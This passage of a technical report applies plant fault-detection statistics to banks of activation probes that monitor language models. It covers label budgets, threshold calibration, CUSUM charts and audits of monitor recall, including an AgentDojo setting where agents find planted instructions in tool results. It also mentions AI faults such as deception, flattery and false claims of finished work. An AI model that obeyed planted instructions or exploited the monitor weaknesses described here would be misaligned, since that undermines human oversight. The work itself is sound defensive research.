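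Engineers can also reverse the pattern, giving each fault its own observer that responds to that fault and not to the others. *Disturbance decoupled functional observers for fault estimation in nonlinear systems* (2023) does this for a chemical reactor with two possible faults, one in the instrument that analyses the product and one in the coolant supply. The observer for the instrument treats the coolant fault as a disturbance and cancels its effect.

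Cancelling effects uses redundant information from the sensors, and Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues (2003) point out in *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis Part I* that this information is limited. A system that uses much of it to tell faults apart usually copes badly with errors in the plant model.

### Comparing several fault models

Multiple-model estimation also runs a bank of simulations, but it treats them as competing explanations. One model assumes a healthy plant, and each of the others assumes a particular fault. Every model starts with a probability. When a new reading arrives, the engineers' software multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that reading under the model, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. *Simultaneous Mode, Input and State Estimation for Switched Linear Stochastic Systems* (2016) gives the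 rule in this form:

new probability of model j = (likelihood under j × old probability of j) ÷ (sum of the same product over all models)

Suppose the tank's level sensor reports every six minutes. The flow meters imply a drop of 5 centimetres in that time. A model with a stuck sensor predicts no change, and a model with a leak of 5 cubic metres an hour predicts a drop of 10 centimetres. The prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, so the likelihood is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where z is the error in standard deviations. The sensor then reports a drop of only 1 centimetre:

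| Model | Old probability | Predicted drop | Error (z) | Likelihood | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.98 | 5 cm | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.1326 | 0.938 |
| Stuck sensor | 0.01 | 0 cm | 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.0088 | 0.062 |
| Leak | 0.01 | 10 cm | 4.5 | 0.00004 | 0.0000004 | 0.000003 |

One odd reading does not make a fault likely, because the starting probability of a fault is low. But if the next two readings also show drops of 1 centimetre, the probability of a stuck sensor rises to 0.30 and then to 0.74. *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter* (2015) applies the method to gas turbine engine sensors, and *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) updates probabilities in much the same way.

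The division at the end is also the method's main weakness, because it assumes that one of the listed models is right. Suppose the inflow meter starts to read 10 cubic metres an hour too low, a fault that is not on the list. The level then rises by 5 centimetres when the meters imply a fall of 5. The prediction errors are 5 standard deviations for no fault, 2.5 for a stuck sensor and 7.5 for a leak. Starting from the same probabilities as before, the calculation gives a 99% probability that the sensor is stuck, even though its reading has just changed, because the other two models fit far worse. Engineers can catch this by checking the total before the division. Here it is about 0.0004, whereas a reading that matched the no-fault prediction would give about 0.98.

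### Learning from past faults

Where engineers have no good simulation, they can train a classifier on records of each fault. Yoon and MacGregor, in *Fault diagnosis with multivariate statistical models part I*, note that statistical models built from ordinary operating data detect faults well but isolate them less well, because the data do not show what causes what. Adding data from past faults helps with isolation. The Bayes classifier is a standard choice, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe it for normally distributed data. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from a new reading to the centre of each fault's past data and chooses the nearest fault, with a correction for how widely each fault's data spread.

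Fault records are scarce, though, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues observe that the records may cover only parts of the abnormal range. Engineers without a simulation to fill the gaps can use their knowledge of cause and effect. *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics fault detection and identification* (2002) combined a map of which measurements influence which others with data from normal operation only. On the Tennessee Eastman process, this method outperformed PCA at detecting and identifying known, unknown and multiple faults.

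Combinations of faults make the shortage worse. If each of n faults can be present or absent, the plant has 2ⁿ possible states, or 1,048,576 for 20 faults. Engineers cannot always predict the effect of a combination by adding up the separate effects of its faults, because faults can interact. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call designing for every combination "combinatorially prohibitive" in a large process.

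Most practical systems therefore cover only combinations of a few faults. In *An MMAE Failure Detection System for the F-16*, Eide and Maybeck ran one model for each single failure of a flight-critical sensor or actuator on the fighter and one for no failure. They used a hierarchy to handle double failures with fewer models running at once. With 20 possible faults, it would take 211 models to cover no fault, each fault and each pair of faults. A hierarchy can start with the 21 models for no fault and single faults and, once it has identified a fault, switch to models that combine that fault with each of the others.

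The classifier, like the three tank models, has trouble with faults that nobody has recorded. It assigns each reading to the nearest past fault, even when the reading is far from all of them. An "open-set" classifier can also label a reading "none of these", usually when it lies too far from every known class. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) builds on earlier designs that set the distance limit with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values.

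### What changes with a bank of probes

A developer who trains a separate probe for each behavior, such as deception or fraud, gets a separate yes-or-no answer for each, and the scores do not have to add up to 1. All the probes can stay below their thresholds, which amounts to "none of these", and several can exceed them at once. In principle, 60 behaviors need only 60 probes, even though they can occur in 2⁶⁰ combinations.

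A probe learns only to separate the examples it has seen, so its score on an unfamiliar fault could be high or low. The MOOD classifier, for example, missed nearly all the invented tool successes, which were absent from its training data. A bank of probes therefore also needs a novelty detector. Testing is needed to see whether a probe still works when two behaviors occur in the same answer, because activations may combine in ways that the separate training sets do not show.

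### How many labels a probe needs

For each new behavior, a developer has to decide how many labelled examples to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) looked for a formula that predicts this number. They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0.

Many public datasets were unsuitable for this, because probes either came close to their best performance after 32 examples or were still improving when the labels ran out. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets with up to a million examples each. The datasets cover false statements, flattering agreement with false claims, breaches of content policies, harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmful requests hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The examples come in pairs that share all or most of their words apart from those that decide the label. In one pair, the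 first user asks which printer turns out passable "twenty pound notes" at home, and the second asks the same about "stage money". A probe cannot do well on such pairs by recognizing a topic or a writing style.

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families. With a million labels on false statements, the error fell steadily with the size of the monitored model, from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). For a model with N billion parameters, they fitted the lowest error a probe can reach as

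floor = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

so each doubling of model size cuts the error by about 14%. In the other four families, the cut ranged from 7% to 24%. With fewer labels, D, the error lies between the floor and guessing:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × 3,400 ÷ (3,400 + D√N)

The formula gives these errors for Qwen2.5:

| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
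| 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Larger models therefore need fewer labels and can reach a lower error. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the smallest needed 8,200 labels to bring its error halfway down from the level of guessing to the lowest it could reach, and the largest needed 240. The single formula is less accurate than these separate fits. It typically misses the measured error by 0.03, and in the worst case by more than 0.11.

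The formula has the same shape for all six tasks, but its constants differ between tasks and model families, so a developer can't apply one behavior's label count to another. The formula is more useful for moving to a larger model. When fitted on at least three smaller models from a family, it predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit did so in 54%.

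The formula also helps with choosing a probe. Wu and Wei compared a linear probe on the last token with a larger design that reads every layer and scores every token. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the formula predicted that the larger design would overtake the linear probe at 9,300 labels, and in the measurements it did so at 9,100.

The results come only from 20 base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, and from prepared texts rather than misbehavior by the monitored model itself. A lower AUROC error also does not show how many faults a probe catches at a strict false-alarm rate.

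### When 80 examples are enough

Ten thousand labels for each of 60 behaviors would come to 600,000. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that some behaviors need far fewer. The study trained probes on Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, using 10 to 590 conversations written by other language models. It trained separate sets of probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

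When the writing models were given a detailed description of the kinds of conversation to write, the high-stakes and harm probes trained on 80 examples came within a few hundredths of the AUROC they reached with 590. Cutting the instruction probes to 80 examples lowered their AUROC by up to 0.21. Two of their four AUROC curves, one for each writing model, flattened at 350 examples, and the other two were still rising at 590.

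Checkervarty found that any greater difficulty in detecting instruction following explains little of the gap. The study divided each behavior into kinds of conversation. For instruction following, these included needless refusals, answers that contradict a supplied document, and replies that stick to an earlier question after the user has moved on. A probe trained and tested on only one kind needed about 11 examples to make half of its total improvement for instruction following, compared with 7 for the other two behaviors.

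Behaviors differ in how well a probe trained on one kind of example works on other kinds. A probe for high-stakes conversations, trained on one kind, scored an AUROC of 0.98 on the others. Probes for harm and instruction following scored 0.86 and 0.80 on the same type of test. Examples of needless refusals evidently teach a probe little about detecting when a model contradicts a document, so each kind needs its own training examples.

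Checkervarty turns this into a rough budgeting rule. A developer lists the K kinds of conversation that a behavior covers, generates some examples of each, and measures T, the AUROC when a probe moves from one kind to the others. The number of examples needed for a single kind then grows by the factor

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For high-stakes situations, K = 4 and T = 0.98 give R = 1.1, so a mixed set needs only slightly more examples than a single kind. For instruction following, K = 6 and T = 0.80 give R = 3, while the measured factor was about 5. The rule came within a factor of two on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples and on 8 of 13 with generated ones. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probe that needs few extra examples from one that needs many, though three behaviors are a small basis for a general rule.

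Adding more synthetic examples does not make up for their poor quality. When the writing models got only a definition of instruction following and one example, the probes averaged 0.71 after 590 conversations. With data from one of the four writing models, the probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.71 after the first 80 examples. Giving the writing models a detailed description of the test conversations raised the final score by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four, but a developer can only write that description if they already know the kinds of failure. Real examples of the right kind brought every probe to at least 0.99, a level the synthetic ones did not reach.

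The gap between 80 examples and 10,000 is probably due mostly to differences between the tests. Wu and Wei removed nearly every clue except the few words that decide the label, and their false statements concern details such as which military service a person joined. High-stakes conversations differ from ordinary ones in many ways. Faults such as an invented test result in an otherwise normal report seem closer to Wu and Wei's pairs, so 80 examples may not be enough to build a detector for them.

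In Anthropic's audit, the category "misleading users" covers eight dimensions. Checkervarty's results suggest treating such a category as several faults, each with its own examples. Similarly, a plant engineer would not expect records of one sticking valve to describe every other valve.

### Replacing probes with small logical rules

Even after a developer has the examples, each probe takes some memory and computation. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) tried to make probes smaller and readable by building them from sparse autoencoder features.

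A sparse autoencoder computes each feature from its own list of weights, as a linear probe computes its score, then sets the result to zero if it is too small. But nobody chooses in advance what each feature should detect. A second set of weights rebuilds the original activations from the active features, and training favors accurate reconstruction with few active features. Many of the resulting features respond to something recognizable, such as promotional offers for insurance, and another model usually writes descriptions of the features afterwards. For Gemma-2-9B, the Google model in the study, the autoencoder turns 3,584 activations at a layer into 16,384 features. Each layer needs its own autoencoder.

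GateWatch reduces each feature to yes-or-no questions: did it fire at the last token, did it fire anywhere in the text, and did it fire at least twice? This gives about two million possible inputs over 42 layers. The software ranks them by how much more often the answer is yes for one class of examples than for the other, and keeps the top few.

It then looks for a short rule that combines them with AND, OR, NOT and "exactly one of". One method searches possible formulas, and another trains a network of logic gates. A third fits a logistic regression, converts it into a circuit using chip-design tools, and removes gates that matter little. The software keeps whichever rule does best on 100 held-out examples. One rule sorts support tickets into IT and human resources by checking whether either of two features fired, one of which responds to employment discrimination and related legal terms.

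Spanioli and David tested the method on 24 tasks with about 1,000 labelled examples each. The table gives mean accuracy, with rules of up to five gates found by the search method:

| Detector | What it reads | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | Layer 20, last token | 83.8% |
| Linear probe on all 16,384 features | Layer 20, last token | 81.7% |
| GateWatch rule | All layers and tokens | 80.5% |
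| GateWatch rule | Layer 20, last token | 74.0% |

The rules come within 1.2 points of the full-feature probe with only 3.8 features on average, which is impressive, but they draw on far more of the model than the probe does. With the same access, they fall 7.6 points behind. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations outperforms both. The argument for GateWatch therefore depends on its rules being small and readable, but Spanioli and David have not tested whether people understand them better than the largest weights of a linear probe. The machine-written descriptions are also sometimes vague or wrong.

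The rules beat the full-feature probe by 2.6 points on 13 tasks where the answer depends on particular content in the text, such as spam or sentiment, but trailed it by 5.6 points on 11 tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other. This difference matters for monitoring because many faults in AI models are of the second kind. For example, a model's claim to have finished its work can be judged false only by comparing it with what the model did.

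Few of the 24 tasks involve faults, and none involves a live AI agent. GateWatch's accuracy of 98.8% on one test set is no better than giving the same answer every time, because 98.8% of the texts in that set belong to the same class.

### Running 1,000 detectors at once

Spanioli and David also ran 1,000 detectors beside Gemma-2-9B on one graphics processor. The table shows how much of the model's normal output speed remained:

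| Detector | One layer, last token | All layers, last token | All layers and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateWatch rules | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Linear probes | 98.1% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Small neural networks | 96.8% | 84.9% | 81.3% |
| Linear probes on selected features | 95.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% |

GateWatch saves a lot of computation compared with neural networks that read the whole model, but very little compared with linear probes. On a single layer, 1,000 linear probes slowed the model by only about 2%. This is more than expected from their arithmetic alone, presumably because the software also has to collect the activations and keep track of results.

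Khatri measured Undercurrent's overhead on a much smaller scale, running GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on a laptop processor. Speed with up to eight probes stayed within 7% of normal, about as much as it varied from run to run. Timing the probes directly showed that eight small neural networks added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time the model took to produce one.

These figures scale differently. Running 1,000 neural networks one after another, at 0.16 milliseconds each, would add 160 milliseconds to the 47 milliseconds the model takes to produce a token. GateWatch avoids this by computing each shared feature once and evaluating all its rules together. Khatri has not measured Undercurrent on a graphics processor, where the model produces tokens much faster and the same probe time would be a larger share of the total.

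A slow detector also forces a choice between speed and coverage. Khatri attached a deliberately slow probe that needed 100 milliseconds per token. If the model waited for the probe, output speed fell by more than half. Otherwise, the probe missed about half of the tokens.

A set of 1,000 detectors can take little computation to run and still be inaccurate. The test with 1,000 GateWatch rules measured speed rather than detection, because at most 48 of the rules were real and Spanioli and David made the rest by swapping in other features. The real rules were wrong on about a fifth of test cases. At 80 to 590 examples per behavior, 1,000 probes would need between 80,000 and 590,000 labelled conversations, and at 10,000 each they would need ten million. Even with that much data, false alarms would add up across the probes.

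## Setting alarm thresholds for many detectors at once

A developer could run 1,000 probes on every conversation, each set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That rate is stricter than in most of the tests described so far, but if the probes erred independently, about 63% of harmless conversations would still raise at least one alarm. With thresholds strict enough to bring that total down to 1%, the probes would miss many more faults, and verifying the thresholds can take hundreds of thousands of harmless conversations. Statisticians and plant engineers have ways to reduce the problem, but each has drawbacks.

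### How false alarms add up

Let p be the false-alarm rate of each detector and n the number of detectors. A harmless conversation gets past one detector with probability 1 − p. If the detectors err independently, it gets past all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

total = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 probes at 0.1% each, (1 − p)ⁿ is 0.37, which gives the 63%.

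Probes that read the same activations are unlikely to err independently. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold however the errors are related:

p ≤ total ≤ min(1, np)

The total false alarm rate is lowest when all the detectors raise false alarms on the same conversations, and highest when no two do. For the 1,000 probes, these limits are 0.1% and 100%, so the developer can learn almost nothing about the total from the individual rates. To measure it, the developer has to run all the probes on the same harmless conversations and count how many trigger at least one alarm.

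The same arithmetic applies to a single detector that is run several times. If an AI agent tries a task ten times, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 5% per attempt raises at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless tasks, assuming independent attempts. A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm at thousands of points in a long conversation. The remedy is to set the threshold on the highest score in each whole conversation or task.

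If each of n detectors has a false-alarm rate of 1%/n, the upper limit on their combined rate, np, is 1%, however their errors are related. Statisticians call this way of setting the rates the Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 probes, each may raise a false alarm on 0.001% of harmless conversations, or one in 100,000.

Such a strict threshold costs a lot of recall. Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless conversations and 3 for faulty ones. Its AUROC is 0.98, which most studies would count as excellent:

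| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 10% |

A probe that catches three faults in four by itself would catch one in ten as a member of the bank.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A developer sets a threshold using a calibration set, a collection of fault-free cases kept apart from the training data. A small set can give a misleading estimate of the false-alarm rate. A probe with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of raising no alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations, so seeing no alarms doesn't establish that the rate is as low as 0.1%.

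Gao uses a standard calculation to find the minimum size. Take the strictest threshold the data can support, which is the highest score among m harmless cases. Its true false-alarm rate can exceed a limit α only if none of the m cases came from the top-scoring fraction α of all harmless conversations. For independent cases, the chance of that is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this chance below δ requires

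m ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, the formula gives 59 cases. The table applies it to banks of different sizes, with a 1% limit on total false alarms and 95% confidence. The last column uses a Bonferroni correction again, dividing the 5% chance of error among the detectors so that a developer can be 95% sure that every threshold in the bank meets its limit.

| Detectors | Total at 0.1% each, if independent | Rate each for a 1% total | Harmless cases to certify one threshold | Harmless cases to certify all |
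|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,300 |
| 60 | 5.8% | 0.017% | 18,000 | 42,500 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001% | 300,000 | 990,000 |

Every probe can use the same 990,000 conversations, and a large AI company handles far more traffic than that. It is harder to know that the conversations are harmless. Anthropic's monitoring suggested an upper limit of 0.01% for one kind of misbehavior. If that share of conversations contained a real fault, 990,000 unchecked conversations would include about 99 faults. A good probe would score those conversations highest, and a threshold set above them would miss similar faults later. Somebody would therefore have to read at least the top-scoring conversations for each probe.

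A developer who cares only about the total false-alarm rate can use much less calibration data. The developer puts the 1,000 scores on a common scale, using separate data, and treats the highest as the score of one large detector. By the formula, 299 harmless conversations are then enough to certify a total rate of 1%. This is an inference from the formula, and Gao did not test it on a bank of probes. The method does not improve recall, because the individual thresholds end up about as strict as before. It also certifies nothing about any single probe, and one badly scaled probe could raise the threshold for the other 999.

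### Limiting the share of false alarms

A developer may accept some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. The false discovery rate is the average share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published the best-known method for controlling it.

The method starts by turning each score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of harmless cases that score at least as high. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

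k-th lowest p-value ≤ k × q ÷ n

where q is the false discovery rate the developer will accept. The k detectors with the lowest p-values then raise alarms. Suppose that in one conversation ten of the 1,000 probes have p-values just under 0.001, and the rest are higher. With q at 10%, the limit for k = 10 is 10 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001, so all ten raise an alarm. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would demand a p-value of 0.0001 from each and raise none.

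The gain disappears in harmless conversations. Every alarm there is false, so even one makes the share of false alarms 100%. The false discovery rate therefore equals the chance of any alarm, and with q at 10%, up to one harmless conversation in ten could raise one. To hold that chance at 1%, the developer has to set q to 1%, and a single probe acting alone then needs a p-value of 0.00001, as before. Since nearly all conversations are harmless, using the method within each conversation achieves little.

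Controlling the false discovery rate is more useful across many conversations. Suppose one probe scores a million conversations in a day, and the developer accepts that half of its alarms may be false. If the 80 lowest p-values are all at or below 80 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00004, all 80 conversations go to a reviewer. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm that day to 5% would require p-values below 0.00000005.

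The developer gets no guarantee about any particular alarm or behavior. If the developer applies the method to several behaviors together, 90 correct alarms about flattery allow ten false ones, and all ten could be about weapons. The method also needs a large calibration set, since producing a p-value of 0.00004 takes at least 25,000 harmless cases. The original procedure assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related in a certain way.

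Newer methods relax some of these conditions. SAFFRON makes each decision as the data arrive rather than at the end of the day, and e-BH works under any dependence between detectors. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends both for systems that run many monitors at once. The paper covers medical prediction and explicitly excludes language models, so applying its advice to a bank of probes is an inference.

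### Adding up evidence over time

All the thresholds so far apply to each reading separately. Plant engineers call a monitor that works this way a Shewhart chart, after Walter Shewhart, who introduced it in the 1920s. The usual version raises an alarm when a reading lies more than three standard deviations from its normal mean. It detects large, sudden faults well but is poor at detecting small, lasting ones.

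A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one reading to the next:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the new reading, in standard deviations above its normal mean, and S starts at zero. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k pulls S back towards zero in normal operation, but S climbs after a lasting upward shift. A second sum catches downward shifts. Engineers usually set k to half the smallest shift they want to catch quickly, and h controls how often false alarms occur (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*).

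*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, gives an example with 15 simulated readings. After the seventh, the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. None of the readings lies beyond three standard deviations, so a Shewhart chart raises no alarm. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises one at the fifth reading after the change:

| Reading | x | S |
|---|---|---|
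| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when the process is healthy and short after a fault. For a Shewhart chart it is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm at each reading, or 1 ÷ 0.0027 = 370 for a healthy process. The same chapter gives these run lengths, including some for the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which averages all past readings but gives recent ones more weight:

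| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA (40% weight on the newest reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect a shift of three standard deviations, so engineers often run both.

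The advantage of CUSUM over Shewhart charts grows with the number of detectors. A bank of 1,000 CUSUMs with these settings would raise about two false alarms per reading. To bring the bank's total down to the rate of a single chart, each chart has to raise false alarms 1,000 times less often. By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to about 12 achieves this, and the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation increases from 10 readings to 24. A Shewhart chart with equally rare false alarms would take about 11,000 readings on average to detect the same shift.

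A CUSUM helps only with faults that last. A model that tells one lie in an otherwise honest conversation may produce one high reading, which later normal readings would cancel out in the running total. The method suits monitoring an agent over thousands of steps, or tracking a daily figure such as the share of answers that trigger the probe for false claims of finished work.

Franck and colleagues apply a CUSUM to an image classifier, a simpler AI model than a chatbot, to monitor whether its stated probabilities still match how often it is right. The method requires no access to the classifier's activations, but it does require the correct answer for each image. The developer of a language model, however, seldom finds out whether a particular answer was deceptive.

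### Readings that depend on one another

The run lengths in the table assume independent readings, but readings taken close together are usually similar. If a reactor is slightly warm now, it will probably be slightly warm a minute from now. Because of this similarity, called autocorrelation, a CUSUM can count one chance deviation several times. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length*, a study of a CUSUM variant, found that false alarms come sooner as positive autocorrelation increases.

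*Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods* (Chin and Apley, 2008) describes two ways to handle autocorrelation. Engineers can widen the limits, or they can fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors, which are roughly independent.

Using prediction errors slows detection. Suppose each reading keeps 90% of the previous reading's deviation. When the process shifts, the first prediction error shows the whole shift, but the model then predicts that 90% of it will continue, so later errors show only a tenth. In simulations with a false alarm every 500 readings on average, Chin and Apley's best EWMA chart detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in independent data after 5.5 readings. With this 90% dependence, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations took 50 readings to detect. A chart designed to detect that pattern of errors took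 31. These methods also need an accurate prediction model, and underestimating the dependence between readings brings back some of the false alarms.

Ignoring autocorrelation can also make a detector raise too few alarms. Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*, simulated a T² chart for two related measurements and found that the result depends on how engineers estimate the normal variation. The ordinary covariance estimate gave fewer false alarms than intended but slower detection. Another common estimate uses the differences between successive readings, which are small when readings resemble their neighbours. With a 95% carry-over, this estimate makes the standard deviation look about 4.5 times smaller than it is, and false alarms become very frequent.

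Language models have the same problem. Activations at neighbouring tokens come from nearly the same text, so 300,000 tokens from a few hundred conversations amount to far fewer than 300,000 independent cases. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds that conversations also depend on each other, because users adjust their requests after seeing earlier answers and tools feed their results back to the model. Most guarantees for thresholds assume that calibration cases and new cases are interchangeable, which is hard to defend here.

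Xie proposes reducing each interaction to one score, such as safety or accuracy, and watching the scores for a lasting change, much as a CUSUM does. After an alarm, the developer may have to suspend the old guarantees and recalibrate. Xie would base the monitoring on prompts and answers. Activations would be optional because they differ between models and outsiders often cannot see them. The article is a position paper and reports no experiments.

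### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests sequential methods for stopping a language model's bad answer before it is finished. It compares a fixed threshold with a more elaborate statistical test. A second model scored the safety of each partial answer after every step, and the fixed-threshold monitor raised an alarm the first time the score fell below the threshold. The researchers calibrated the threshold on whole answers, so a long answer did not account for more than its share of the allowed false alarms.

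One of their two calibration methods promises less than Gao's and needs less data. It accepts a threshold if

(false alarms among the harmless calibration cases + 1) ÷ (harmless calibration cases + 1) ≤ target rate

This method keeps the false-alarm rate below the target on average over many possible calibration sets, but the rate can exceed the target for a particular set. If each of 1,000 probes needed a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the method would require at least 99,999 harmless cases instead of 300,000. Their other method gives a guarantee with a stated confidence, as Gao's does.

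The elaborate test comes from Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*. After each step it computes

M = (likelihood of the scores so far if the answer will fail) ÷ (likelihood of the same scores if it will succeed)

and raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. For successful answers the average of M stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the answer is. If every step's score is three times as likely in a failing answer, M goes 3, 9, 27 and passes the limit of 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate at the third step. For 0.001% the limit is 100,000, which M passes at the eleventh step. As with the CUSUM, a much stricter limit costs a moderate delay, provided the evidence keeps coming.

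The guarantee requires the true likelihoods, but developers have to estimate them. When Schirmer and colleagues ran the test on mathematics problems solved by a small Mistral model, its false-alarm rate exceeded the targets of 5% and 10%. A second version, which sets its limit from calibration data, stayed within both targets, as did the simple thresholds.

The simple thresholds did surprisingly well. On the mathematics problems, they stopped wrong answers about halfway through on average, much earlier than the elaborate tests did, but the elaborate tests caught more wrong answers. On two collections of harmful exchanges, the simple thresholds were again faster. They caught more of the exchanges in one collection, while the elaborate tests caught more in the other.

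The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. A classifier trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful text in one collection, while a general-purpose safety model caught less than 80% in the other. Schirmer and colleagues also tried scoring each step by the probability the model gave to its own least likely token, which requires no extra model. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using this score caught around half of the wrong answers, compared with more than 90% using the second model's scores. False-alarm rates of 5% to 50% are far too high for a large bank of detectors, and none of these scores came from a probe.

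### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao's main contribution is an audit of monitors that do read activations. It asks whether a threshold chosen in advance, for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% or 10%, holds up on new cases. The four settings are:

- **High-stakes conversations.** The monitor detects high stakes in the inputs that McKenzie and colleagues collected.
- **Refusals.** The monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model writes anything.
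- **AgentDojo.** This is a test environment in which an AI agent finds instructions planted in the results of its tools. The monitor predicts whether the agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, will carry them out.
- **ST-WebAgentBench.** An agent operates customer-management software in a web browser, and the monitor, which reads Qwen2.5-7B, predicts whether it will fail its task.

Refusals, like high stakes, only stand in for faults here. In each setting Gao trained one monitor on activations, one on information visible without them, such as the text, and one on both. The table gives the results for the combined monitors:

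| Setting | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | 5% threshold: false alarms | 5% threshold: recall | 10% threshold: false alarms | 10% threshold: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.96 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

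Gao had required a recall of at least 80% at both thresholds, and no monitor achieved it. Adding activations to the visible information still helped in two settings. At the 5% threshold, it raised recall from 38% to 64% for high-stakes conversations and from 61% to 72% for refusals.

Another AgentDojo monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had the widest gap between AUROC and usefulness. Its AUROC was 0.92, the highest in that setting, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 positive cases. The AUROC compares single attempts, whereas a case consists of up to ten attempts at the same task and counts as caught if any harmful attempt raises an alarm. The 5% threshold was the second-highest of 100 scores, one from the highest-scoring safe attempt in each harmless calibration case. No attempt in the test, harmful or safe, scored above it. At the 10% threshold,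 the monitor caught four of the 38 cases with no false alarms.

These failures have three different causes, and each needs a different remedy.

By the formula above, a 10% threshold needs at least 29 independent harmless cases for calibration, and a 5% threshold needs at least 59. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. Too few cases can also make a threshold too strict. With 69 high-stakes calibration cases, only the highest score qualified as a threshold under the 5% limit, and the actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%. Some of the missing recall in that setting is therefore probably due to the small calibration set, and more harmless cases would fix this.

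**Overlapping scores.** The refusal monitors had 372 calibration cases, which was more than enough. When Gao removed the safety margin from the activation monitor's 5% threshold, recall rose only from 72% to 75%, because too many refusals scored no higher than the top few percent of other requests. More calibration data cannot change that, so the developer needs a better detector.

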